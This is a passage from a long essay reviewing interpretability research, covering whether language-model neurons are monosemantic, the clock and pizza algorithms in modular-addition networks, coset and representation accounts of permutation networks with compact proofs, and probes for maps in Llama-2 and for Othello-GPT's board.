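| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even if each of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect label, a person who spent one second on each would need 79 hours to read the labels for a single token. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to understand a whole prediction by reading its neurons. But a large machine can have many simple parts, so the number of neurons isn't evidence that they are mixed. A researcher with a narrower question, such as why the model named the wrong city, may need to read far fewer labels.

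Sparse autoencoders are not obviously better in this respect. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons were as sparse a set of units as the autoencoders' features, and used the neurons to trace circuits. This removes one of the main reasons for preferring the features, but one can still prefer them in the hope that each has only one meaning.

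inneratom-ai also found that the 7.8 percent that Tigges and colleagues kept depends on what one counts. Their model has a shared expert that is active on every token, and they left it untouched. With its neurons included, the model was really keeping about 18 percent of its active neurons. When the group ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12 percent to stay within the same loss.

The router may also make expert neurons look more specialized than they are. If a router sends an expert only computer code, all of that expert's neurons will seem specialized for code. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The group has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the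 choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, so the result may not hold there.

### Do the descriptions predict anything?

A description based on a neuron's top examples will naturally fit those examples. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which they then tested in several ways.

They gave a description to another model, which had to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. But a description can score this well while missing one of the things the neuron responds to. If 95 percent of a neuron's strong activations are on Colorado and 5 percent are on something unrelated, a judge using a description that mentions only Colorado would get 95 percent of the activating passages right and nearly all of the random ones. With equal numbers of each, that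 is about 97.5 percent overall. Superposition predicts neurons of roughly this kind, so the result fits both theories. Near misses, such as passages about Utah or Wyoming, would be a harder test of the description.

Predicting the strength of each activation is more demanding. The researchers removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse. Then, at tokens where the neuron had been strongly active, they filled in activations that a model had guessed from the description. This reversed 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could reverse. For example, if removing the neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible replacement lowered it by 0.008, the guessed activations would lower it by about 0.006. This is a much stronger result than the same score for resemblance, the measure used in the 2023 study, would be, because it measures how well the guesses can replace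 the real activations in the model.

The agents also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is similar to testing the curve detectors with artificial curves. The result shows that the description captures something that drives the neuron, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

To look for other functions, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused each activation and which later neurons used it, then grouped activations with similar routes into "modes". This improves on sorting top examples by topic, because two texts that look unrelated to a reader may activate a neuron by the same route. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

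The choice of texts is another limitation. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people wanted to understand these models largely because they behave unexpectedly, so an explanation should work on unfamiliar inputs. testingthewaters proposes testing explanations on gibberish, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model must learn on the spot. This objection applies equally to sparse autoencoders, but it is particularly relevant to superposition because rare features that share a neuron would be most likely to appear in unusual text.

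### What a neuron adds

All of these descriptions start from what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap looked at what it contributes to the model's output. Their "John" neuron, for example, has two functions when classified by its inputs but only one when classified by its output. Neither count is wrong, since they measure different things.

They read the output vectors with a tool called the J-lens. Elie describes the measurement behind it in *J-space, open models*. A researcher slightly changes the residual stream at one layer, records how the final layer changes, and averages the result over many texts. The average shows which words a given vector typically makes more or less likely.

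In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This result is more informative than the sparsity results. If a network used one neuron to write two unrelated features, the neuron would add both whenever either was needed, and other neurons would have to cancel the one that wasn't. We would expect this fairly often under at least the simplest form of superposition. The main weakness is that the J-lens translates vectors into words, so it could miss a second concept that has no word of its own or that affects the output only indirectly.

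The pair also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Otherwise, a researcher would need a new dictionary for every layer.

The results for facts were more complicated. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, which fits superposition's suggestion that the network spreads facts across neurons. But the neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, which superposition gives no particular reason to expect. A good control would be to show raters the neurons for one fact and ask them to pick that fact from a list.

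Neurons are already useful for some tasks, whichever theory is right. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons in open models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Adding neurons' output vectors to a model steered its behavior about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviors that someone had hidden in a model by further training.

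### More facts than neurons

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher previously at Apollo Research, thinks Cammarata is right that many supposedly mixed neurons have one meaning. He still expects superposition to be true, mainly because language models seem to perform more independent computations, including looking up facts, than they have neurons. He doesn't see how a network could do this if each neuron had only one meaning.

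He is also unimpressed by the experiment in which a layer of InceptionV1 shrank to 10 neurons and those neurons still didn't mix unrelated things. Superposition works well only with large numbers of neurons, so he would not have expected to find it there. He worries that top examples give a plausible but incomplete picture, even of the neurons in the essay that look clearest.

The arithmetic of storage supports part of his argument. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for setting the weights of a block of neurons so that it stores facts without training. The number of weights required grows in proportion to F log F, where F is the number of facts, which is the best possible rate. Storing a million facts, each with a million possible answers, takes about 20 bits per fact, or 20 million bits. If each weight held one bit and each neuron had 8,192 weights,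 about 2,400 neurons would be enough, or one for every 400 facts.

So a network does not need a neuron for every fact, and an efficient one won't have one. This leaves open whether its neurons are mixed. A neuron for basketball could help with facts about hundreds of players and still have one meaning. Combinations of such neurons could tell a million facts apart, since 20 neurons that are each on or off have 1,048,576 combinations. But the network must also turn each combination into the right answer, and Heimersheim argues that it may not be able to do this for so many facts if every neuron has only one meaning.

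He distinguishes representing many features in a small space, which Elhage and colleagues demonstrated, from computing more functions than there are neurons. Evidence for the latter from small networks is mixed. One network appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced its advantage to an accidental mixing of the inputs, and the advantage vanished when the mixing was removed. Heimersheim has also posted a piece concluding that a version trained with a different measure of error probably does compute in superposition.

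Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps. She thinks a well-trained model near its full capacity has something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its neurons. Superposition is much more necessary in the stream, where in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, about 459,000 neurons write to only 4,096 numbers.

She also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64. If 100 other features are present, their overlaps partly cancel, but the remaining noise is about 10/64, or 16 percent of a feature's strength. A network might tolerate this much noise in the stream, but the errors would grow if the neurons added more noise at every layer. Correcting them would take up capacity, and she doubts that this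 would be worthwhile.

Her remaining argument relies on a method that splits a model's weights into simpler components. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, describes the method, which found fewer active components in the neuron blocks than there were neurons. We would expect more components if the blocks were computing more functions than they had neurons, so this is some evidence that they were not. But the method may have merged components or missed some, and Linsefors co-wrote the paper.

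Her view fits the measurements fairly well. Neurons that read from a crowded stream would pick up some interference, which would often make them weakly active, so deleting their weak activations would do little damage. Their strong activations could still have one meaning. If she is right, Cammarata is largely correct about neurons, but researchers will still find superposition when they study the stream that connects them.

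### The reception of the essay

The essay drew extravagant praise, and one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, also records several objections. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

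Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be roughly right, because labeling a neuron is much easier than explaining what the network does with it. If 100 labeled neurons feed another 100, there are 10,000 weights between them, and we can't tell from the labels alone which weights matter or why.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture. Before the essay appeared, his team had already moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to solving practical problems directly, a change that Nanda, Lewis Smith and their colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). From that point of view, whether neurons can detect harmful text matters more than whether 90 percent of them serve a single function.

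Chris Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. He isn't defending sparse autoencoders, which he had earlier mocked in rap lyrics called *Methodological disaster zone*. There he compared them to older statistical methods and predicted that causal methods would win.

Cammarata conceded to MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90 percent estimate with its own labeling study.

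## Small networks that add: one ring-shaped plot, two algorithms

Superposition and recursive generalization make only loose predictions about any one neuron, which is partly why it is hard to decide between them. The rival theories about small networks trained to do arithmetic are much more exact. Each theory is a formula for the network's output, so researchers can work out where the formulas disagree and measure the output there.

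### Why the numbers form a ring

Adding modulo p means adding two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, dividing the sum by p and keeping the remainder. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorized those pairs, but its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. It had evidently learned a general method, and they set out to identify it.

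Such a network learns an embedding for each number, which is a list of values (128 in this case). The embeddings start out random, and nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. After training, though, a plot of the embeddings along two well-chosen directions often shows the numbers evenly spaced around a ring.

The number a sits at the angle wa, so its coordinates are (cos wa, sin wa). The frequency w is 2πk/p for some whole number k. If k is 1, the numbers are in order around the ring, and if k is 17, each number is 17 places further round than the one before. A ring suits the task because p steps of size w make a whole number of turns, so 14 and 2 have the same angle when p is 12.

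*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the ring a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a theory of how it emerges from random starting weights. But in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that only 34 percent of their one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings. In some of the others, the numbers formed a line or a three-dimensional curve.

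Even a perfect ring shows only where the network places each number before combining it with another. Two algorithms can start from the same ring and combine the numbers differently.

### Multiplying or averaging

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described, later named the clock, adds the two angles. The network can't read off an angle directly, but it can find the coordinates of the point at angle w(a + b) by multiplying the coordinates it has:

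cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

It then gives each candidate answer c a score of cos w(a + b − c). The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer.

On a single ring with p = 113, the right answer scores 1 and the candidate next to it scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied therefore used five rings, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is off by 8 is next to the right one on the k = 14 ring but far from it on some of the others. If all five rings count equally, it scores about 1.4 in total, compared with 5 for the right answer.

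The evidence for this account was good. The clock formula explained 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

The clock algorithm depends on multiplication, which ordinary layers of neurons do not do easily. A transformer can multiply using attention, the part of the network that controls how much information passes from one token to another. Attention multiplies that information by an amount that depends on the input, so it can produce terms like cos wa cos wb.

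Zhong and colleagues trained one network with standard attention and another with attention fixed at a constant, so that the second could only add embeddings together before they reached the ReLU neurons. Both networks learned to add modulo 59, and both had ring-shaped embeddings. The second appeared to use a different algorithm, which the researchers called the pizza because it works with points inside the circle.

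The pizza begins by averaging the two embeddings. The average lies halfway between the two points on the ring, and its coordinates are

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The part in parentheses is a point at half the angle of the sum, which is what the network needs. The factor in front depends only on the difference between the inputs and shrinks the signal as they move toward opposite sides of the ring.

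The averages of pairs with the same sum all lie on one line through the center, some on each side of the center. The network therefore has to ignore which side the average is on and double its angle. It can do both with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons can compute |x|, since one can output x when x is positive and the other −x when x is negative. The final score is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c), which is the clock's score multiplied by the shrinking factor.

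The two algorithms differ most for numbers on opposite sides of the ring. Take p = 12 and k = 1, so that w is 30 degrees. The number 3 is at 90 degrees, or (0, 1), and 9 is at 270 degrees, or (0, −1). The clock computes 0 × 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1 for the first coordinate and 1 × 0 + 0 × (−1) = 0 for the second. The point (1, 0) represents 0, which is 3 + 9 modulo 12. The pizza averages (0, 1) and (0, −1) and gets (0, 0), so every candidate scores zero. The points for 2 and 8 also average to (0, 0), although 2 + 8 is 10, so nothing later in the network could recover the answer from this ring.

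Other pairs that sum to 0 show how the signal fades and returns:

| Pair | Point the clock computes | Average in the pizza | Strength of the pizza's signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 and 11 | (1, 0) | (0.87, 0) | 0.87 |
| 2 and 10 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| 3 and 9 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 and 8 | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| 5 and 7 | (1, 0) | (−0.87, 0) | 0.87 |

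The experiments set p to primes such as 59 and 113, for which no two numbers are exactly opposite. Some come close, and their signal falls to about 0.03 when p is 59. A network can compensate by using several rings, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one ring usually aren't on another. The three main rings of the constant-attention network had k equal to 17, 3 and 44. For the inputs 0 and 26, the signal is 0.03 on the first ring but 0.53 on the second and 0.34 on the third.

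### The measurements that separated them

Before anyone had described the pizza algorithm, researchers had no particular reason to check whether the correct answer's score depended on a − b. Under the clock algorithm it doesn't, but the same is true under many other theories, and a small dependence could have been mistaken for noise. In the pizza formula the score does depend on a − b, which made this the obvious thing to measure.

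Zhong and colleagues call their measure distance irrelevance. For each difference between the two inputs, they calculated how much the right answer's score varied among the pairs with that difference. They then averaged this over all differences and divided by the variation among all pairs. If the difference completely determines the score, as in the pizza algorithm, the result is 0. If the difference has no effect, the result is close to 1.

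A second measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how the output responds to changes in each input. For a given candidate answer, a researcher finds the direction of the small change to the embedding of a that would most raise the answer's score, and does the same for b. Gradient symmetricity is the similarity of these two directions, averaged over many examples, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The two directions are the same in the pizza algorithm, because only the average of the embeddings matters. They can differ in the clock algorithm, which multiplies the embeddings, so that the best change to a depends on b.

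They also cut each network's embeddings down to three rings and tested it again.

| Measurement | Clock predicts | Pizza predicts | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | High | 0 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy with three rings | Same at every distance | Worse for nearly opposite pairs | 91.4 percent | 100 percent |

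The constant-attention network closely matched the pizza algorithm. Using only one of its rings, the network had an accuracy of 32.8 percent, which fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. That formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the network's scores on a single ring, but the clock formula, which was wrong for this network, still explained about 75 percent. Someone who tested only the clock formula might have accepted it and attributed the remaining 25 percent to imperfect training.

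The standard-attention network was closer to the clock but did not match it exactly. Under the clock formula, the similarity between the two best changes is cos w(a − b), which averages 0 over all pairs. This network scored 0.33. Zhong and colleagues thought that some networks might mix the two algorithms. When they varied the strength of attention from none to full, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch.

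### Are they really two algorithms?

Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that similar networks trained on similar data learn similar circuits, an idea known as universality. If it is true, what researchers learn from one network should help them understand others. The clock and the pizza looked like a counterexample, because a small change to a network's design seemed to produce a different algorithm for the same simple task.

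*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two are versions of one algorithm, which it compares to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 11 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, it must be 11. Each remainder narrows the answer to a few numbers, and only 11 fits both.

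Because 59 is prime, it can't be split into smaller factors, so the exact theorem doesn't help with addition modulo 59. Researchers have proposed that networks do something similar with approximate groups. Each neuron becomes active when the answer falls within a stretch of neighboring numbers on one ring. The stretches on different rings contain different numbers, and the right answer is the one number that lies in all of them. The researchers proved that the number of rings a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, p. The number of rings in trained networks grew at about this rate, whether the design was supposed to produce clocks or pizzas.

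The similarity is real, but it doesn't refute the earlier distinction. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a general search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. But two programs can follow the same procedure and still fail on different inputs, and predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires the lower-level description.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, claiming that the clock does not occur naturally in practice. They downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and plotted the neurons' sums just before the ReLU, grouping the neurons by frequency. The clock computes the angle of a + b before this step, so its points should form a thin ring, with all pairs that have the same sum in one place. The pizza's averages should fill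 a disc. Both networks produced a disc, and two directions captured more than 99 percent of the variation in each.

They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pair of inputs most activated each neuron. With both standard and constant attention, the pairs clustered around a = b, as expected if the neurons add the two inputs with matching phases. The method could detect a real difference, because it gave a clearly different result for a design that kept the two embeddings apart until the neurons combined them. That design's plots formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and needed four directions. The disc is a flattened version of this torus, so they conclude that all four designs use related shapes to compute the same thing.

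The disc is strong evidence against the exact clock. But the paper's conclusion that the two attention designs are very close on every measure goes further than its data. Neither of the older measures separates every network of one design from every network of the other, but the paper still found a very strong difference between the designs in gradient symmetricity and a smaller one in distance irrelevance. It also reports that, in networks with standard attention, a few neurons partly respond to the sum a + b in the way the clock requires.

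These results fit best with a network that mostly averages and multiplies a little. To test this, a researcher could remove the multiplied part from the standard-attention network. If that part compensates for the pizza algorithm's weakness, the network should get worse mainly on nearly opposite pairs.

### Multiplication and months

The wrong plot can make a clean algorithm inside a network look messy. Earlier researchers trained transformers to multiply modulo a prime and found that the embeddings used all frequencies, whereas networks trained on addition use only a few. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, argues that the full set of frequencies appeared because the numbers were listed in their usual order.

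Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one well-chosen number. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, starting with 3⁰. To multiply 2 by 6, one can write them as 3² and 3³ and add the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5, the remainder of 12 divided by 7. Listing the numbers in this order turns multiplication into addition, and a few frequencies are enough. The earlier researchers had measured the frequencies correctly, but the apparent difference between the two tasks came from how they had arranged the numbers.

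A language model might use neither algorithm for everyday questions about cycles. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B handles hours, days and months. To find the month six months after August, the model uses a general addition mechanism to get 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, instead of going around a ring of 12. Someone who knew only the small networks and saw the months plotted in a ring might well have wrongly guessed that the model used one of their algorithms.

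### Shuffling five objects

A similar dispute concerns networks that learned to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and doing one after another always gives one of the 120. Mathematicians call such a collection a group and call combining its members multiplication. The integers modulo p also form a group under addition, so the two tasks are closely related.

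Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (*A Toy Model of Universality*, 2023) concluded that the networks use representations. A representation assigns a matrix, a square table of numbers, to each permutation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. In the simplest useful representation, each matrix is a single number, which is 1 if the permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Two odd permutations combine into an even one, just as −1 × −1 = 1. Larger representations carry more information, and those that can't be split into smaller ones are called irreducible.

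In their account, the network looks up the matrices for the two inputs, multiplies them, and gives the highest score to the permutation whose matrix matches the product. The clock is a special case in which each number's matrix is a rotation. Their main evidence from the outputs was that just two patterns, each derived from one irreducible representation, explained 84.8 percent of the variation in the network's 120 scores.

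Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign that it multiplied matrices, except those with a single entry. Instead, nearly every neuron responded the same way to all the permutations within certain sets. For example, 24 of the 120 permutations leave object 5 in place 5. They form a subgroup, because doing any two of them in turn also leaves object 5 there. Another 24 move object 5 to place 1, another 24 to place 2, and so on. These five sets are the subgroup's cosets.

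Stander and colleagues give an example of how a neuron could use cosets. Suppose it checks whether the combined permutation moves object 5 to place 1. The first permutation moves object 5 to one of the five places, and the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on the place. The second permutation moves whatever is in one of the five places to place 1, and the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on that place. The total is zero only if the two places match, in which case object 5 ends up in place 1. Because the ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of object and place, identify the permutation.

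They argued that cosets could explain most of the evidence for representations. The outputs would show the same two patterns if the network were counting how many cosets the right answer shared with each candidate. They also intervened on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both made no difference. When they replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which would let one neuron do the work of two, the average loss fell from about 2 in a million to less than 1 in a trillion. There was no reason to expect this from the representation account. They concluded that "more than one theory can be consistent with observational data", even in a network this small.

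### Testing an explanation with a proof

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tested the coset explanation and a new one of their own by checking whether each could be used to guarantee the network's accuracy. They took the method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which introduced it for small transformers that find the largest of several numbers.

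Anyone can measure such a network's accuracy by trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations. A good explanation should make this faster, because it shows which cases must turn out the same. The researcher uses the explanation to build an idealized network and calculates the right answer's lead in it, then the most that the real network's deviations from it could reduce that lead. If the right answer for a pair leads by 5 and the deviations can reduce the lead by at most 3, the real network must be correct on that pair, but if they could reduce it by 8, the method guarantees nothing. The share of pairs with a guarantee is a proven lower limit on accuracy.

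The coset explanation yielded a guarantee of 0 percent for every network. It identifies which permutations a neuron treats alike but leaves much of the neuron's behavior unspecified, and a proof has to assume the worst about anything unspecified. Wu and colleagues did not get a useful guarantee from the representation explanation either, because it does not explain what the ReLU neurons do.

Their own explanation combines representations and cosets. The easiest example to picture is the permutations of four objects, which can stand for the corners of a tetrahedron. Each permutation corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron, which can be written as a matrix, and these matrices form a representation. The permutations that send one corner to a particular place form a coset. The neurons' weights correspond to the positions of the corners along a line, so a neuron can look like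 part of a representation and also respond the same way to every permutation in a coset. Both research groups had correctly described individual neurons, but neither had explained how the neurons work together.

This also explained why, in the earlier results, networks learned one representation for five objects much more often than another whose matrices are the same size. Wu and colleagues found that the common one needs a set of only 5 points, while the other needs 10. A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of points, so the common representation needs 25 neurons and the other needs 100.

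In the idealized network, the right answer leads by the same amount for every pair of permutations, so the program can find the lead by checking a single pair. The program took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying everything. Of 100 networks, 45 received a guarantee of at least 95 percent, and most of the rest got 0 percent. These failed proofs showed the researchers which networks they did not yet understand. When they looked inside, many of these networks did not fit the explanation. In some, for example, neurons were missing for certain pairs of points.

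A guarantee of zero is weak evidence against an explanation, because the explanation may be sound and the researcher's proof too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues say this about their own treatment of cosets. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence in an explanation's favor, because the program computes it without assuming that the explanation is correct. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also credits the method with rewarding accuracy and simplicity together.

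Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network in which the coset explanation could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. The likelihood ratio for the original results was therefore probably close to 1. They were weaker support for cosets than they had seemed, although failed interventions could have counted against cosets.

More recently, McCracken and colleagues conjectured that networks trained on any group will use cosets or approximate cosets, though they tested only modular addition. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyzes training mathematically and derives a link between what networks learn and the irreducible representations of any finite group. The two positions are compatible if Wu and colleagues are right, since the neurons they describe involve both cosets and irreducible representations.

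*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) used a similar approach to help explain how the ReLU neurons produce the pizza's output, a step it notes earlier researchers had left unexplained. It found that the neurons approximate an integral. Each responds to the two inputs at a slightly different angle, and their summed outputs approximate the pizza formula, much as the total area of many thin strips approximates the area under a curve. Wu and colleagues report that this insight also led to guarantees on the network's error.

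Proofs of this kind are still limited to very small networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies the main obstacle as small errors that the explanation does not account for. The proof must assume that these errors all push the answer in the wrong direction, and the worst-case error grows as they pass through the network. A guarantee would be much more valuable for a language model, which has too many possible inputs to test individually, but it would also be much harder to obtain.

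## Maps and game boards recovered from activations

The theories about the Llama-2 map are much less precise than the formulas for the adding networks. One theory is that the model has something like a map, and the other is that it has only word statistics, from which a researcher who already knows where places are can construct a map.

### A map from place names

Gurnee and Tegmark collected 39,585 names of cities, lakes, buildings and other places, leaving out any whose Wikipedia article had fewer than 5,000 views over three years. They ran each name through the model and recorded the numbers in the residual stream at the name's last token. Their probe predicts latitude as one weighted sum of these numbers and longitude as another. They fit the weights to minimize squared error on the training places plus a penalty on large weights, which discourages memorization.

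The probe's score is R², the share of the variation in the true coordinates that its predictions explain. Always guessing the average location scores 0, and perfect predictions score 1. On places not used to fit it, the probe scored 0.91 for the largest Llama-2 model and 0.88 for the smallest. A more flexible, nonlinear probe reached only 0.93 on the largest model.

Marcus objected that ordinary text already contains a rough map. Dallas and Austin both appear in sentences about Texas, and Chicago and Milwaukee in sentences about the Great Lakes. He cited studies from 2009 and 2017 that had recovered geography from word statistics with much simpler methods. Gurnee and Tegmark replied in their paper that earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. But both theories predict that a larger model trained on more text would yield a better map.

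The geometry could come from the probe's training labels, as in Gurnee and Tegmark's example of a model that stores only countries. Suppose the activations record only how strongly a name is associated with each region. If Texas is at about 99 degrees west and the Great Lakes at about 85, the probe can place a city associated equally with both at 92.

To test a version of this idea, Gurnee and Tegmark removed one country at a time from the probe's training data. If the model stored only the country of each place, the probe couldn't position a country it had never seen. For each place, they measured the percentage of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guessing gives 50 percent. For the largest model, the figure was 7 percent with the country included and 16 percent without it. The probe usually put the missing country in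 the right direction but not in the right spot. This is evidence that the model doesn't store only countries, but they acknowledge that it doesn't rule out a hierarchy of regions. For example, a feature for "Europe" would be enough to put France roughly where it belongs.

The cities in the Atlantic are weaker evidence for Marcus's argument than they look. A probe that minimizes squared error places an ambiguous city name between its possible locations. If the activations for "Cambridge" fit England and Massachusetts equally well, the best guess for its longitude is halfway between 0 and 71 degrees west. The probe could therefore put Cambridge in the ocean even if the model represented both locations exactly.

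The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Marcus consulted, also noticed that the map treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180, so neighboring islands on either side of the 180-degree meridian have labels that differ by almost 360. The break in the map may also be due to the labels. A probe that predicted positions on a three-dimensional globe would show whether the model represents the two ends as meeting.

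### What the names give away

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asked how well one could predict the coordinates without the language model. A predictor that used only runs of two to four characters from each name scored 0.61 on the world map. These runs can indicate location because endings such as "-ville" and "-grad" are common in some countries and rare in others. About a quarter of the names in the dataset also included a state or province, which Gurnee and Tegmark moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County".

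| Places | R² from the letters alone | Smallest Llama-2 | Largest Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Garg calls the score from the letters the floor. On the world map, the floor is 0.61 and the largest model scores 0.91, which closes about 77 percent of the gap between the floor and a perfect score of 1. In New York, where many names contain a borough or a number, the model's score does not exceed the floor by more than the margin of error. The New York map is therefore no evidence that Llama-2 encodes where places are in the city.

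The floor rules out spelling as the explanation for the world map, but Marcus's explanation was that certain words appear together in the training text. A better control for his theory would fit the same probe to co-occurrence counts for the same 39,585 names. If that probe also scored 0.91, the map would not be evidence of anything beyond word statistics.

To test whether the model uses the map, Davis suggested asking it for the distance between a city that the probe puts in the Atlantic and one that the probe places correctly. If the model uses those positions, its answer should be wrong by a matching amount, and Davis bet that it wouldn't be. But the Cambridge example shows that a correct answer might mean only that the probe had misread a good map.

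Gurnee and Tegmark intervened on a few neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's. Setting one of these neurons to zero made the smallest model worse at predicting "Europe" after a passage calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes there. A neuron that represents a region would explain this as well as one that represents a coordinate. They also list only the ten passages with the largest effects. Their result for time is stronger, because fixing one neuron at different values changed the decade in which the model placed a famous song, a film and a book.

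The abstract Marcus quoted claimed that language models learn "literal world models". A later version claims only that they have "basic ingredients of a world model", which fits the evidence better.

### The Othello board and its labels

Board games allow a cleaner test because the researcher knows the true state of the board at every move. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. A disc can therefore change color many times after a player places it.

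In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5, with no mention of a board or colors. The network learned to predict a legal next move 99.99 percent of the time. A version trained without any game that opened at C5 still did so 99.98 percent of the time, so the network had not simply memorized games.

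Li and colleagues then trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Linear probes mislabeled at least 20 percent of squares, not much better than the roughly 27 percent for an untrained network. A nonlinear probe with its own layer of ReLU neurons cut the error to 1.7 percent. They concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with different labels, calling each disc "mine" or "yours" according to whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly.

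Arithmetic shows why the labels made such a difference. If "mine" counts as +1 and "yours" as −1, and black's turn counts as +1 and white's as −1, then a disc is black when the product of the two numbers is +1.

| Disc | Player to move | Product | Color |
|---|---|---|---|
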